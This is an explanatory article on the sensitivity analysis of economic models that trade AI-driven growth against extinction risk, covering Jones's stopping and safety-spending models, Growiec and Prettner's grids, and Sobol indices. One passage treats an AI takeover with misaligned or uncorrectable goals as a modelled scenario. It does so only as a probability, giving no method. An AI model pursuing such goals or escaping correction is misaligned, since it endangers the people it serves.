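# Global sensitivity analysis of economic models that weigh AI-driven growth against extinction risk

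## What do these models compute, and what does a sensitivity analysis ask of them?

In a growth-versus-extinction model, using artificial intelligence (AI) raises consumption but also raises the chance of human extinction. Economists use such models to work out how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth, or how much it should spend to reduce that risk. The answers depend on inputs that nobody can measure well: the yearly chance of extinction, the growth that AI would bring, and the rate at which extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the model's output. The analysis is global when all the inputs vary together over their whole ranges.

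The first model to consider is by Charles I. Jones, an economist at Stanford, who circulated it as a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), and published it the following year in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). Later work uses it as a point of reference. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) pairs it with a 2025 paper in which Jones addresses the spending question. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports that, in Jones's model, explosive growth outweighs the extinction risk only if people have close to logarithmic utility or can expect to live much longer. Jones disclaims any exact answer because it depends on parameters that "we cannot precisely quantify".

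### Jones's simple model

Suppose a society can run a powerful AI for T years and then switch it off for good. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, called the growth boost, so T years of use multiply consumption by exp(gT). Jones uses g = 10% as his example. He regards this as a generous assumption, since consumption in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for the past 150 years.

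Each year of use also carries a hazard δ, the probability per year that AI use ends humanity. Humanity survives T years with probability exp(−δT), which is exponential because the hazard applies only if humanity has survived so far. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%.

Jones then removes time from the problem almost entirely. Society picks T once and faces the whole risk immediately. If it survives, everyone consumes the higher amount forever after. With today's consumption set to 1, expected welfare is

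W(T) = (N/ρ) · exp(−δT) · u(exp(gT)),

where N is the number of people, ρ is the discount rate (the rate at which future welfare loses weight) and u is a utility function, which assigns a number to how good a year of life is at a given level of consumption. Death counts as zero.

The factor N/ρ multiplies everything, so it cannot affect which T is best. Tom Houlden points out in a summary of the paper for non-economists that discounting has no effect on when to stop because all the benefits arrive at once. A sensitivity analysis of this model would therefore attribute none of the variation in T to the discount rate. This result has limited significance because it follows from the assumption about timing. It fails in Jones's second model, where growth unfolds over the years and AI may also lengthen lives.

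Houlden also objects that the simple model has no growth when the AI is off. A society that would grow at 2% a year without AI gives up less by stopping, so its best T is shorter. Jones notes that the model also omits the possibility that spending on safety, or waiting, might lower the hazard. The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would dispute.

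### Curvature and the value of a year of life

Everything now depends on u. Jones uses a form that is standard in macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) when γ is not 1, and u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1.

The curvature parameter γ governs how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, and γ = 1 gives log utility. The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead, so it is essential in a model about extinction. It does not affect the value of extra consumption.

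When γ exceeds 1, utility has an upper bound, ū, however large consumption becomes. With γ = 2, for example, the second term of the formula is −1/c, which shrinks towards zero as c grows, so utility approaches ū but never exceeds it. Jones's calibration, explained below, gives ū = 7 in this case, so u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Utility is 6 today (c = 1), 6.5 if consumption doubles and 7 if consumption becomes infinite. A society with these preferences should therefore refuse a single gamble on infinite consumption if the chance of extinction exceeds 1/7, about 14%, because at 1/7 the gamble's expected utility is (1 − 1/7) × 7 = 6, the same as today's utility. Log utility has no upper bound, so a large enough finite rise in consumption can compensate for any risk short of certain extinction.

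To compare lives with consumption in a common unit, Jones uses the value of a year of life, which is what a person would give up for one more year alive, expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption. The formula is v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c), where c is yearly consumption and u(c) is the utility of a year of life. Dividing u(c) by u′(c), the utility of one more unit of consumption, converts it into consumption, and dividing by c converts that into a multiple of yearly consumption.

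Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million for the United States. Economists infer such values from what people pay to avoid small risks of dying. He divides it by the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, which gives $250,000 a year. That is 6.25 times annual consumption per person, which is about $40,000, and Jones rounds the ratio to 6.

He then chooses ū afresh for each γ so that v(1) = 6 every time. This step is easy to overlook, but it fixes what γ means in all the results. A change in γ leaves the value that people put on a year of life today where it was and alters only how fast that value rises with consumption:

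- for γ = 1, v(c) = 6 + ln c;
- for γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1;
- for γ = 3, v(c) = 6.5c² − 0.5.

If consumption doubles, the value of a year of life rises from 6 times yearly consumption to about 6.7 times under log utility, 13 times at γ = 2 and 25.5 times at γ = 3. Richer people have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further growth, and both changes happen sooner when γ is higher. By the same formulas, at γ = 2 a person with half the average consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own yearly consumption. Jones concludes that poor people would be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI.

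### The stopping rule

Consider whether to run the AI for one more year. The cost is a probability δ of losing lives that are worth v(c) years of consumption for each year lost. The benefit is a rise of g in consumption. Running on is worthwhile as long as

δ · v(c) < g, or equivalently v(c) < g/δ.

Calculus gives the same condition. The logarithm of W(T) is a constant plus −δT + ln u(exp(gT)), and its derivative with respect to T is −δ + g/v(c). The term g/v(c) shrinks as consumption grows, because v(c) rises with c whenever γ is 1 or more. The derivative can therefore cross zero only once, from positive to negative, and W(T) is at its maximum there. So the rule is to run the AI until the value of a year of life reaches g/δ, which Jones calls the AI benefit-cost ratio.

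For every γ, the value of a year of life starts at 6, so the AI should never run if g/δ is below 6. With g = 10%, this means it should never run if the hazard δ is above one sixtieth, or about 1.7% a year.

When g/δ exceeds 6, the solution for log utility takes one step. Setting 6 + ln c equal to g/δ, and using the fact that ln c = gT, gives

T* = 1/δ − 6/g (γ = 1).

For γ = 2, setting 7c − 1 equal to g/δ gives c = (g/δ + 1)/7, and so

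T* = (1/g) · ln[(g/δ + 1)/7] (γ = 2).

Jones's general solution, with ū replaced by the value that his calibration implies, covers every γ above 1:

T* = [1/(g(γ−1))] · ln{[(γ−1)·g/δ + 1] / [6(γ−1) + 1]}.

As γ falls towards 1 this expression approaches the log formula, so curvature can vary continuously without a jump.

With g = 10% and δ = 1%, g/δ = 10. Under log utility, T* = 100 − 60 = 40 years. Consumption rises by a factor of exp(4), about 55, and the probability of extinction is 1 − exp(−0.4), about one in three. At γ = 2, T* = 10 × ln(11/7) = 4.5 years, consumption rises by 57%, and the probability of extinction is 4%. Both sets of figures match those Jones reports.

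Under log utility, the large gamble of running the AI for 40 years gives a survival probability of 0.67 and a utility of 10, so expected utility is 6.7, compared with 6 for never running it. At γ = 2, the same 40 years would give an expected utility of about 4.7 (0.67 × 6.98), which is far worse than never running it. The best choice at γ = 2 reaches only about 6.08, so a society would lose much more by running the AI for too long than by never running it.

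Multiplying the log solution by δ gives δT* = 1 − 6δ/g, which implies, though Jones does not spell it out, that the total risk a society should accept depends only on the ratio g/δ. Halving the hazard from 1% to 0.5% a year lengthens the optimal run from 40 to 140 years and raises the accepted probability of extinction from 33% to 50%, because society uses the safer technology for so much longer. As the hazard shrinks towards zero, the accepted risk approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63%. At γ = 2, by contrast, the accepted risk peaks at about 5.4%, when g/δ is near 17, and declines on either side. How long to run the AI and how much risk to accept are thus different outputs of one model, and an input that matters a great deal for one may matter less for the other.

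### From one answer to a spread of answers

For sensitivity analysis, the model is a function that takes γ, g, δ and today's value of a year of life and returns T*. None of the four inputs is known. Jones remarks that his two illustrative hazards, 1% and 2% a year, are "completely made up". Even for the value of a year of life, which seems more certain, using the unrounded 6.25 instead of 6 would shorten the 40-year run to 37.5 years.

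Other writers start from much higher hazards. Gan reports a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with a 75% chance of catastrophe over an 18-month burst of AI progress. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control, which need not mean extinction. A 75% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, or about 0.92 a year if spread evenly over the 18 months, which is roughly ninety times Jones's lower figure. In his model, no growth boost below 550% a year would justify such a hazard.

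An input distribution represents this kind of ignorance by specifying which values an input may take and how probable each of them is. For example, a uniform distribution from 0.5% to 1.5% treats every hazard in that range as equally likely. The analyst has to use judgement to choose the distribution, and also has to decide whether the inputs vary independently. They may not, because in Jones's view the world in which AI brings enormous growth is also the one in which it seems most likely to pose an existential risk. If so, high values of g and high values of δ should tend to occur together.

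Once the inputs have distributions, the output has one too. Analysts usually estimate it by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each input at random from its distribution, runs the model on that set of values, stores the answer, and repeats the process thousands of times. Each complete set of inputs is called a draw. Four sets of round numbers, chosen by hand to stand in for random draws, illustrate how Jones's formulas turn inputs into an output.

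| γ | g | δ | g/δ | T* (years) | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.8% | 15 | 75 | 45% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.9% | 8.9 | 4.3 | 4% |
| 1 | 6% | 1.2% | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.5% | 30 | 9.9 | 5% |

Some of the answers are exactly zero, several are a few years, and occasionally one is many decades, so no single value is typical.

Variance is the most common measure of such a spread. It is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the answers. One can calculate it by hand when only one input is uncertain. If γ stays at 1, g stays at 10%, and δ is uniform between 0.5% and 1.5%, the mean of 1/δ is ln(3)/0.01 = 109.9, so the mean of T* is 49.9 years, ten years more than T* at the average hazard. The mean of 1/δ² is 1/(0.005 × 0.015) = 13,333. Subtracting the square of 109.9 leaves a variance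 of about 1,264 and a standard deviation of about 36 years. The range of δ has to stay above zero because, if the uniform distribution started at zero, 1/δ would have an infinite mean and T* would have no finite variance under log utility.

A calculation like this one is an uncertainty analysis, which establishes how uncertain the output is, whereas a sensitivity analysis establishes where that uncertainty comes from. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, insist on separating the two and complain that economists often call an uncertainty analysis a sensitivity analysis. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, apply the same distinction to simulation. They say a Monte Carlo exercise is not a global sensitivity analysis unless someone then examines how the outputs relate to the inputs.

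One way to look for the source of the uncertainty is a local analysis, which takes the derivative of the output at one chosen point. Under log utility, the derivative of T* with respect to δ is −1/δ². Raising the hazard by one hundredth of a percentage point therefore shortens the run by about a year when the hazard is 1%, and by about four years when it is 0.5%. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) point out in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* that a local method gives insight only into the point where the analyst applies it.

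One-at-a-time analysis takes larger steps, changing one input while all the others stay at their baseline values. With a baseline of γ = 1, g = 10% and δ = 1%, increasing the hazard from 0.5% to 1.5% lowers T* from 140 years to 7. Increasing the growth boost from 8% to 12% raises T* from 25 years to 50. By this measure, the hazard matters more over these ranges. But both results assume log utility, and neither shows how the hazard affects T* when γ is 2 or when growth and hazard change together.

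Saltelli and colleagues give several reasons why modellers vary one input at a time. Modellers learn to think in derivatives, they trust their baseline and do not like to stray far from it, and they know that any change in the output must come from the one input they changed. Saltelli and colleagues add that varying all the inputs at once may reveal a range of outputs so wide that the client would rather not see it.

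Their objection to the practice is geometric. Every possible combination of inputs can be represented as a point in a box with one dimension for each input. One-at-a-time analysis moves from the centre of the box along lines parallel to its sides, so it never leaves the ball that just touches the faces. In three dimensions the ball fills about half of the box, and in ten it fills a quarter of one percent. For the four inputs of Jones's model, the same formula gives 31%. Even within the ball, the analysis covers only the lines, which have no volume. It never reaches the corners of the box, where several inputs are extreme together.

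Global analysis covers the whole box of input values, including its corners, by varying all the inputs together and attributing the spread of the output to them. The definition of "global" is not quite settled. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) includes one-at-a-time analysis because it varies each input over its full range. Saltelli and colleagues reserve the term for methods that vary the inputs together, though they also allow methods that repeat small steps from many starting points. Their definition is more useful here because the effect of each input in Jones's model depends on the values of the others.

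For that model, a sensitivity analysis measures how much of the spread in T* is due to each of γ, g, δ and the value of a year of life when all four vary over ranges the analyst considers plausible. Saltelli and colleagues name two uses for the result. It shows which inputs are worth studying further, because learning the true value of an input that accounts for a large share of the variance would narrow the result the most. It also shows which inputs account for almost none of the variance, so that the analyst can fix them without resolving disagreements over their values.

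## How have the authors of these models tested their inputs so far?

Most economists who build growth-versus-extinction models vary their uncertain inputs, using one-at-a-time analysis, grids, or joint sampling. In a grid, the economist picks a few values for each of several inputs and solves the model at every combination. Joint sampling is Monte Carlo simulation with several inputs drawn at once. Only joint sampling assigns probabilities to the input values, and those probabilities are needed to calculate the output's variance and divide it among the inputs.

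Jones tested the simple model in *The AI Dilemma* on a grid of three curvature values and two hazard values, holding the growth boost at 10%. A year later, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) tested inputs much more extensively. He varied them one at a time, mapped combinations of them, and then sampled five jointly.

### Jones's model of safety spending

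Jones assumes society will develop AI in any case and asks how much income it should give up to make extinction less likely. He starts from Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The United States in effect gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit that risk. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least as large.

In the model, a representative person has income y and spends x of it on mitigation, which leaves c = y − x for consumption. The extinction risk strikes once, at the end of a period of T years. (In Jones's earlier model T was the number of years of AI use. Here it is the length of the wait.) The person chooses x to maximise

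u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V,

where δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x, V is the utility of the life that remains if humanity survives, and β discounts that utility to the present. Income comes from outside the model. AI may be the reason it grows, but the growth boost is not among the inputs that Jones varies, and the person weighs only consumption now against survival later.

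At the best x, a little more consumption is worth exactly as much as the survival it could have bought:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V.

Jones rewrites this in terms of s = x/y, the share of income that goes to mitigation:

s/(1 − s) = η · δ(x) · βV/(u′(c)·c).

Here η is the percentage by which the extinction risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last factor is the value of remaining life as a multiple of yearly consumption. Cautious guesses of 0.01 for η, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life give 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so it could be optimal to spend nearly 2% of GDP. The 180 is a $10 million value of life divided by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person. Spread over 40 remaining years, it comes to 4.5 times yearly consumption for each year of life. The earlier model had 6 because Jones used a lower consumption figure there.

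To go beyond guesses, he needs a formula for how spending lowers the risk. He chooses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 · exp(−αx).

Without any spending on mitigation, the risk is δ0. Unlimited spending would remove a share φ of it, leaving (1 − φ)δ0. How fast the risk falls with spending depends on α, which has no natural scale. Jones therefore replaces α with a quantity that people can at least debate, the fraction ξ of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent one year's GDP on mitigation. A period lasts T years, so one year's GDP is 1/T of the period's income, and α = −T · ln(1 − ξ). With δ0 = 1%, φ = 0.5 and ξ = 0.5, half a percentage point of risk is removable. Spending one year's GDP would cut this removable risk to 0.25 points, and spending a second year's GDP would cut it to 0.125.

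With income set to 1 and curvature γ = 2, the condition for optimal spending becomes

exp(αs) = α · w · (1 − s)², where w = φδ0 · β · V/u′(1).

Jones calls w the willingness to pay. It is the expected loss of life from the removable risk, valued in years of GDP. The left side of the equation rises with s and the right side falls, so there is at most one solution.

In Jones's baseline, the value of life starts at 180. Jones scales it down to 135 because someone with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the risk strikes in ten years, and discounting at 1% a year lowers it to 122. Multiplying by the removable risk of 0.5% gives w = 0.61, or 61% of a year's GDP. With α = 10 × ln 2 = 6.93, the solution is s = 15.8%, at which both sides of the equation are about 3.

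Jones also gives an approximation that anyone can work out by hand:

s ≈ w − 1/(ξT).

Jones's approximation sets optimal spending equal to the willingness to pay minus a penalty for ineffective spending. At the baseline this gives 0.61 − 0.20, or about 40% of GDP, which is far above the true solution, and Jones says the approximation is not valid for spending on that scale. With δ0 at 0.5% it gives about 10%, which is close to the exact 8.3%, but partly by luck. The approximation replaces α, whose true value is 6.93, with ξT, which is 5. Using the true α in the penalty term would give 16%, so this error partly offsets another.

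The same formulas determine when society should spend nothing. If the first dollar of mitigation is worth less than a dollar of consumption, s is zero. In Jones's approximate form this happens when

ξT · w < 1.

The exact condition has α in place of ξT. At the baseline, α · w is 4.23, well above 1. By this condition, spending would fall to zero if δ0 alone fell to 0.24%, φ alone to 0.12, or ξ alone to 0.15. Smaller reductions are enough when several inputs fall together, because the condition multiplies them together.

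The units in this model may be inconsistent. At the baseline solution, society spends 15.8% of GDP in each of ten years, a total of 1.58 years' GDP. This removes two thirds of the removable risk, or 0.33 percentage points. At 122 years of consumption per life, that gain is worth about 0.41 years' GDP, so by Jones's own values the programme costs almost four times what it is worth. The mismatch seems to arise because the risk function counts T years of spending, while the utility term, which uses a value of life measured in years of consumption, counts the cost of only one. If the value of life were also in ten-year units, α · w would be 0.42 and the best spending at the baseline would be zero. Jones's introduction avoids the problem by spreading the willingness to pay over the 10 or 20 years before the risk strikes, but all the solutions he reports use the unadjusted formula. Sampling the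 inputs could not have exposed the mismatch, because every draw uses the same formula.

### What Jones sampled and what he held fixed

Jones first changes one input at a time from the baseline, and optimal spending stays above 5% of GDP in every case. He then maps the combinations of effectiveness inputs at which optimal spending reaches at least 0.5% of GDP. Finally he draws five inputs at random, 10 million times, from these distributions:

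| Input | Baseline | Uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without mitigation, δ0 | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Share of that removed by one year's GDP, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk strikes, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones mentions no correlation between the inputs. His January 2025 draft uses the same five distributions as the March version.

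A uniform distribution builds in assumptions even though it looks neutral. ξ enters the model as −ln(1 − ξ), which is 0.69 at ξ = 0.5, 2.3 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. A uniform distribution for ξ therefore makes the strength of safety spending very uneven, with a long tail of highly effective programmes, and it has to stop short of 1 because α would be infinite there. T averages 12.5 years in the draws, so the sampled ranges are not centred on the baseline. The 2% ceiling on δ0 is low compared with the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10% depending on the question, so he repeats the whole simulation with a ceiling of 10%.

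In every draw of the main simulation, curvature (γ) is fixed at 2, the discount factor at 0.99 a year, and the weight on future generations at zero. Solving Jones's equation again with other values gives an idea of how much these choices matter. At the baseline, γ = 1 raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 18.0% of GDP, and γ = 3 lowers it to 14.2%. Curvature has little influence because Jones holds the value of remaining life at 180 for every γ, so γ affects only how painful it is to give up consumption. Raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% lowers optimal spending to 13.6%.

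The weight on future generations matters much more. Jones tests one alternative, in which people care about a future population as large as the present one. He values each future life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, since it has yet to begin, so the total at stake triples. This nearly doubles the baseline answer, to 29.5%. He also runs a separate simulation for this case and shows the results with and without concern for future generations as side-by-side histograms. Because he doesn't vary the weight as an input within a simulation, its contribution can't be compared with that of δ0 or ξ.

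Jones reports the mean across his draws, the share of draws in which spending is zero (a third in the main simulation) and the share in which it is at least 1% of GDP. This is an uncertainty analysis in the sense of Saltelli and colleagues. The March 2025 version contains no variance decomposition, and the abstract of Jones's published chapter (2025) refers only to "most of the scenarios and parameter combinations considered". Jones explains that spending is zero in draws where the risk is low and the way of reducing it is ineffective. This follows from his formula, but it does not establish which of δ0, φ and ξ accounts for most of the spread. The existing draws would be enough to estimate how much each input contributes on its own.

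### Growiec and Prettner's grids

Growiec and Prettner (2026) report the most extensive grids, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, revised in April 2026. They imagine a benevolent planner who must decide whether to allow transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Consumption grows at 1.75% a year for ever without an AI takeover and much faster with one, but after a takeover humanity may die out, either at once because the AI's goals conflict with human welfare, or later because an AI that was safe at first cannot correct its goals. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much of this risk the planner would tolerate, and how much consumption the planner would give up each year to eliminate it.

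For tolerated risk they vary three inputs together: five growth rates under AI (5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%), four discount rates (0.2%, 1%, 3% and 5%) and four curvatures (0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2). That makes 80 combinations, and they solve them again for each kind of extinction risk. In the case of immediate extinction, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner tolerates a risk of 45% at γ = 1, 0.28% at γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% at γ = 2. (One passage of the paper prints the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the table and the later discussion both have 0.28%.)

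The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In the February 2026 slides *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Growiec (2026) used a baseline of γ = 2 and reported a tolerable risk of one in 100,000. Two months later, with the same model and other inputs, the paper used a baseline of γ = 1.5 and reported a tolerable risk more than 200 times as high.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that their results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion. Their tables support this only with a qualification, because γ does more in their model than in Jones's. They use u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), where C is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, and they do not reset the value of life when γ changes. One can recover the value of C they use for today. Under log utility, welfare is proportional to ln C + growth/ρ, where ρ is the discount rate. With 5% growth under AI and a 5%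 discount rate, the tolerated risk in their table is 5.53%, so

(ln C + 0.35)/(ln C + 1) = 1 − 0.0553,

which gives ln C = 10.76 and C of about 47,000. The other entries that this calculation can check, including those for γ = 1.5 and 2, fit the same number, with one exception. At γ = 1.5, 5% growth and a 1% discount rate, the number implies a tolerated risk of 0.11%, but the table has 0.17%. That is the same figure, digit for digit, as its entry for 10% growth, so it is probably a copying error. It looks like consumption in dollars, with subsistence at one dollar a year.

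By Jones's definition, the value of a year of life today is ln C = 10.8 times yearly consumption at γ = 1, 2(√C − 1) or about 430 times at γ = 1.5, and C − 1 or about 47,000 times at γ = 2. Changing γ in these tables therefore also changes the value of life, by far more than any evidence on what people pay to avoid risk would justify. Jones keeps this value at 6 times yearly consumption for every γ. Setting C = 16 gives the same value at γ = 1.5. If growth with AI is 30% and the discount rate is 3%, welfare is then proportional to 1/0.03 − 0.25/0.03875 = 26.9 without AI and to 1/0.03 − 0.25/0.18 = 31.9 with it. The planner would tolerate a risk of 1 − 26.9/31.9, or about 16%, instead of 0.28%. The value of life may be the most influential input in this model, but Growiec and Prettner never vary it separately.

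Growiec and Prettner's range for γ is open to dispute as well. They prefer values above 1, citing estimates of individual risk aversion. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, derives lower values from studies of how the value of a statistical life varies with income. (The slides are dated 2023, although the paper they discuss is from 2025.) These studies find that the value of a statistical life rises by 0.5% to 1% when income rises by 1%. In Jones's utility function, this elasticity equals γ plus 1/v, where v is the value of a year of life. With v = 6, γ is between about 0.3 and 0.8. Most of that interval is below the lowest value in Growiec and Prettner's grid, and all of it is below Jones's fixed value of 2.

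When γ is below 1, utility has no upper bound, and welfare is infinite if consumption grows fast enough relative to the discount rate. In the table for immediate extinction at γ = 0.7, the maximum acceptable risk is below 100% in only 3 of the 20 combinations. In 12, the planner accepts any risk short of certainty, and in the remaining 5, welfare is infinite with or without AI, so the two cases cannot be compared. An analyst who sampled these inputs jointly would have to narrow the ranges or choose an output that stays finite.

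For willingness to pay, Growiec and Prettner fix γ at 1 and vary only growth under AI and the discount rate, in six panels that differ in the risk the planner wants to avoid. Unlike Jones, they define willingness to pay as the share of consumption that people would give up every year, forever, to live in a world with safe AI instead of risky AI. The following figures, converted from their tables, show the results for four of the panels at the lowest and highest values of both inputs.

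| Risk to avoid | Growth 5%, discount rate 0.2% | Growth 40%, discount rate 0.2% | Growth 5%, discount rate 5% | Growth 40%, discount rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 100% | 100% | 11% | 33% |
| 10% risk of immediate extinction | 97% | 100% | 69% | 85% |
| 10% immediate risk, then 10% risk after 50 years | 100% | 100% | 72% | 88% |
| 1% immediate risk, then 1% risk after 50 years | 50% | 98% | 12% | 20% |

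The other two panels concern a hazard that builds up as consumption grows. In one of them, the strength of the hazard changes from cell to cell, so comparing cells does not show the effect of growth or discounting alone.

Willingness to pay rises with growth, because safe AI is worth more when it makes people richer, and falls with the discount rate. The size of each effect depends on the other input. For the pair of 1% risks, raising growth from 5% to 40% adds 48 percentage points to willingness to pay when the discount rate is 0.2% and 8 points when it is 5%. Varying growth at a single discount rate would show only one of these effects. For a 10% risk of immediate extinction under log utility, the share that people keep is exp[−0.1 × (ln C + growth/ρ)], so growth and the discount rate affect it only through their ratio. The table therefore has the same entry for 10% growth with a 1% discount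 rate as for 30% growth with a 3% discount rate.

Growiec and Prettner restrict these panels to γ = 1 because at higher curvatures the planner would either reject the AI or pay almost everything to make it safe. They regard this choice as conservative because it gives a lower bound. Because the panels don't vary curvature, which Growiec and Prettner consider the most important input, they cannot be used to compare its effect with that of the discount rate.

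Growiec and Prettner vary the probability of doom by scenario. They calculate it by multiplying the conditional probabilities that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, and that its goals are wrong from the start or go wrong later. They list nine sets of values, chosen by hand to match the published opinions of well-known people. Setting all four probabilities to 0.5, for instance, gives a 19% probability of doom. They decline to put a distribution on any of the four, and instead ask what level of risk the planner would accept.

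A full grid includes the combinations of extreme input values that one-at-a-time analysis misses, but its cells are not weighted by probability. A discount rate of 0.2% takes up as much of each table as one of 3%, though nobody has claimed that the two are equally likely. To compute variance shares from these tables, one would first have to assign a probability to every row and column. The number of cells also multiplies with each added input. Testing five values for each of Jones's five sampled inputs would already require solving the model 3,125 times.

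### Houlden's extension and its optimisation error

Tom Houlden's post on *The AI Dilemma* extends Jones's simple model, adding new inputs. In his version, risk and growth unfold over time, the economy grows at 2% a year whenever the AI is off, and society can pause before deployment to make the AI safer. The discount rate affects the answer in this version, although it drops out of Jones's.

Houlden varies these inputs in small grids. Growth without AI has a modest effect in most cases, but in one case close to log utility it shortens the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15, and in another it makes deployment not worthwhile. He then considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly hazard from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with 30% growth once the AI runs. In the cases he tries, the pause raises welfare only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the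 larger reduction. The largest gain is 3.27% of the discounted value of the future. In the other cases the pause lowers welfare because it delays growth. Whether the discount rate matters therefore depends on curvature, and a global analysis measures this kind of interaction.

In the last exercise, society chooses how long to pause, and the hazard falls exponentially during the pause. At a decline of 10% a year, a five-year pause would reduce a hazard of 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause would reduce it to 0.27%. On 14 August 2025 Houlden announced that the code behind this exercise's table of optimal pauses had mistakenly found local optima instead of global ones. A local search stops at the first peak it reaches, even if there is a higher one elsewhere. With the corrected code, some of the optimal pauses are longer than zero. Houlden left the original table in place and linked to the new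 code.

Such an error is easy to miss in a single table, and it distorts a sensitivity analysis. If the solver stops at the wrong peak for some inputs and the right one for others, the output jumps for numerical reasons, and the jump looks like an effect of whichever input changed. If the solver always returns zero, an influential input appears to have no effect. Growiec and Prettner had a milder version of this problem when their algorithm for one kind of risk failed to converge under log utility, so they substituted γ = 1.0001. Jones's spending equation is less prone to such errors because it never has more than one solution.

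### Parameter importance outside the extinction models

Inputs have been ranked for a related model, which estimates how fast AI might transform the economy. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, built the model, and the research institute Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. The accompanying website, presented in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, has a Monte Carlo report based on 10,000 samples. A second version of the report uses a more aggressive distribution for the computing power needed to automate all productive tasks, so it tests the effect of changing a whole distribution rather than a single value. A separate page covers parameter importance, but Epoch AI calls it "a superficial sensitivity analysis" and recommends the Monte Carlo report as more important. The model has no extinction term, so the ranking does not apply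 to the question of how much risk to accept.

No published study appears to have computed Sobol indices or Morris measures for a growth-versus-extinction model. Sobol indices divide the variance of an output among the inputs and their interactions. Morris screening ranks inputs by how much the output changes when one input at a time is changed, starting from many different points. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle, because each run of Jones's spending model requires solving one equation in one unknown, and he has already solved it 10 million times.

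## How do Sobol indices divide the spread of an answer among the inputs?

Sobol indices are named after the Russian mathematician I. M. Sobol'. In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, Sobol' (1990) proved that a function of many variables splits into terms that depend on one variable, on two, and so on, and proposed a Monte Carlo algorithm for estimating the sensitivity to any group of variables. The paper was in Russian, and most writers cite the 1993 English version. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, Sobol' (2001) called the indices "more or less evident" and the algorithm the main breakthrough. Homma and Saltelli (1996) built on this work in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models* and proposed the total index.

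The definitions are easiest to follow on an output that one can work out by hand. Willingness to pay in Jones's spending model is such an output:

w = k · δ0 · φ · L,

where δ0 is the extinction risk, φ its removable share and L the value of remaining life in years of consumption. The factor k = 0.678 reduces L to allow for the ten-year wait, from 180 to 122 at the baseline. The period stays at ten years throughout the example, so k is a constant.

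The other three inputs keep Jones's uniform distributions: 0% to 2% for δ0, 0 to 1 for φ, and 90 to 270 for L. Because these inputs are independent, the mean of w is k times the product of their means, or 0.61 years' GDP. The indices below are new calculations from his formula and distributions.

### The conditional mean and the first-order index

Suppose someone learned the true value of δ0 but nothing more about φ and L. The best estimate of w would then be its average over all values of φ and L at that δ0. This average, the conditional mean E(w | δ0), here equals 0.678 × δ0 × 0.5 × 180, or about 61 times δ0. It is zero if δ0 is zero, 0.61 if δ0 is 1%, and 1.22 if δ0 is 2%.

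Before anyone learns δ0, the conditional mean is itself uncertain, and it has a variance. A uniform distribution has a variance of one twelfth of its squared width, so this one is 1.22²/12 = 0.124. The variance of w with all three inputs uncertain is 0.345, by a calculation that comes later. The ratio of the two, 0.36, is the first-order index of δ0. For any output Y and input Xi, the definition is

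Si = Var[E(Y | Xi)] / Var(Y).

The averaging inside the brackets distinguishes this measure from a one-at-a-time analysis, and it is easy to get wrong. The textbook chapter *Sensitivity Analysis*, for example, mistakenly describes the numerator as the variance when one input varies and the others stay at nominal values. For willingness to pay, this mistake would not change the numerator, because w is proportional to each input and the other inputs' baseline values are also their means.

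In Jones's earlier model of how long to run the AI, averaging over γ would greatly change the hazard's measured effect. With a 10% growth boost and log utility (γ = 1), raising the hazard from 0.5% to 1.5% a year shortens the best run by 133 years. If γ is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the average best run falls by only 72 years, from 75.5 years to 3.8. The hazard's first-order index uses this average.

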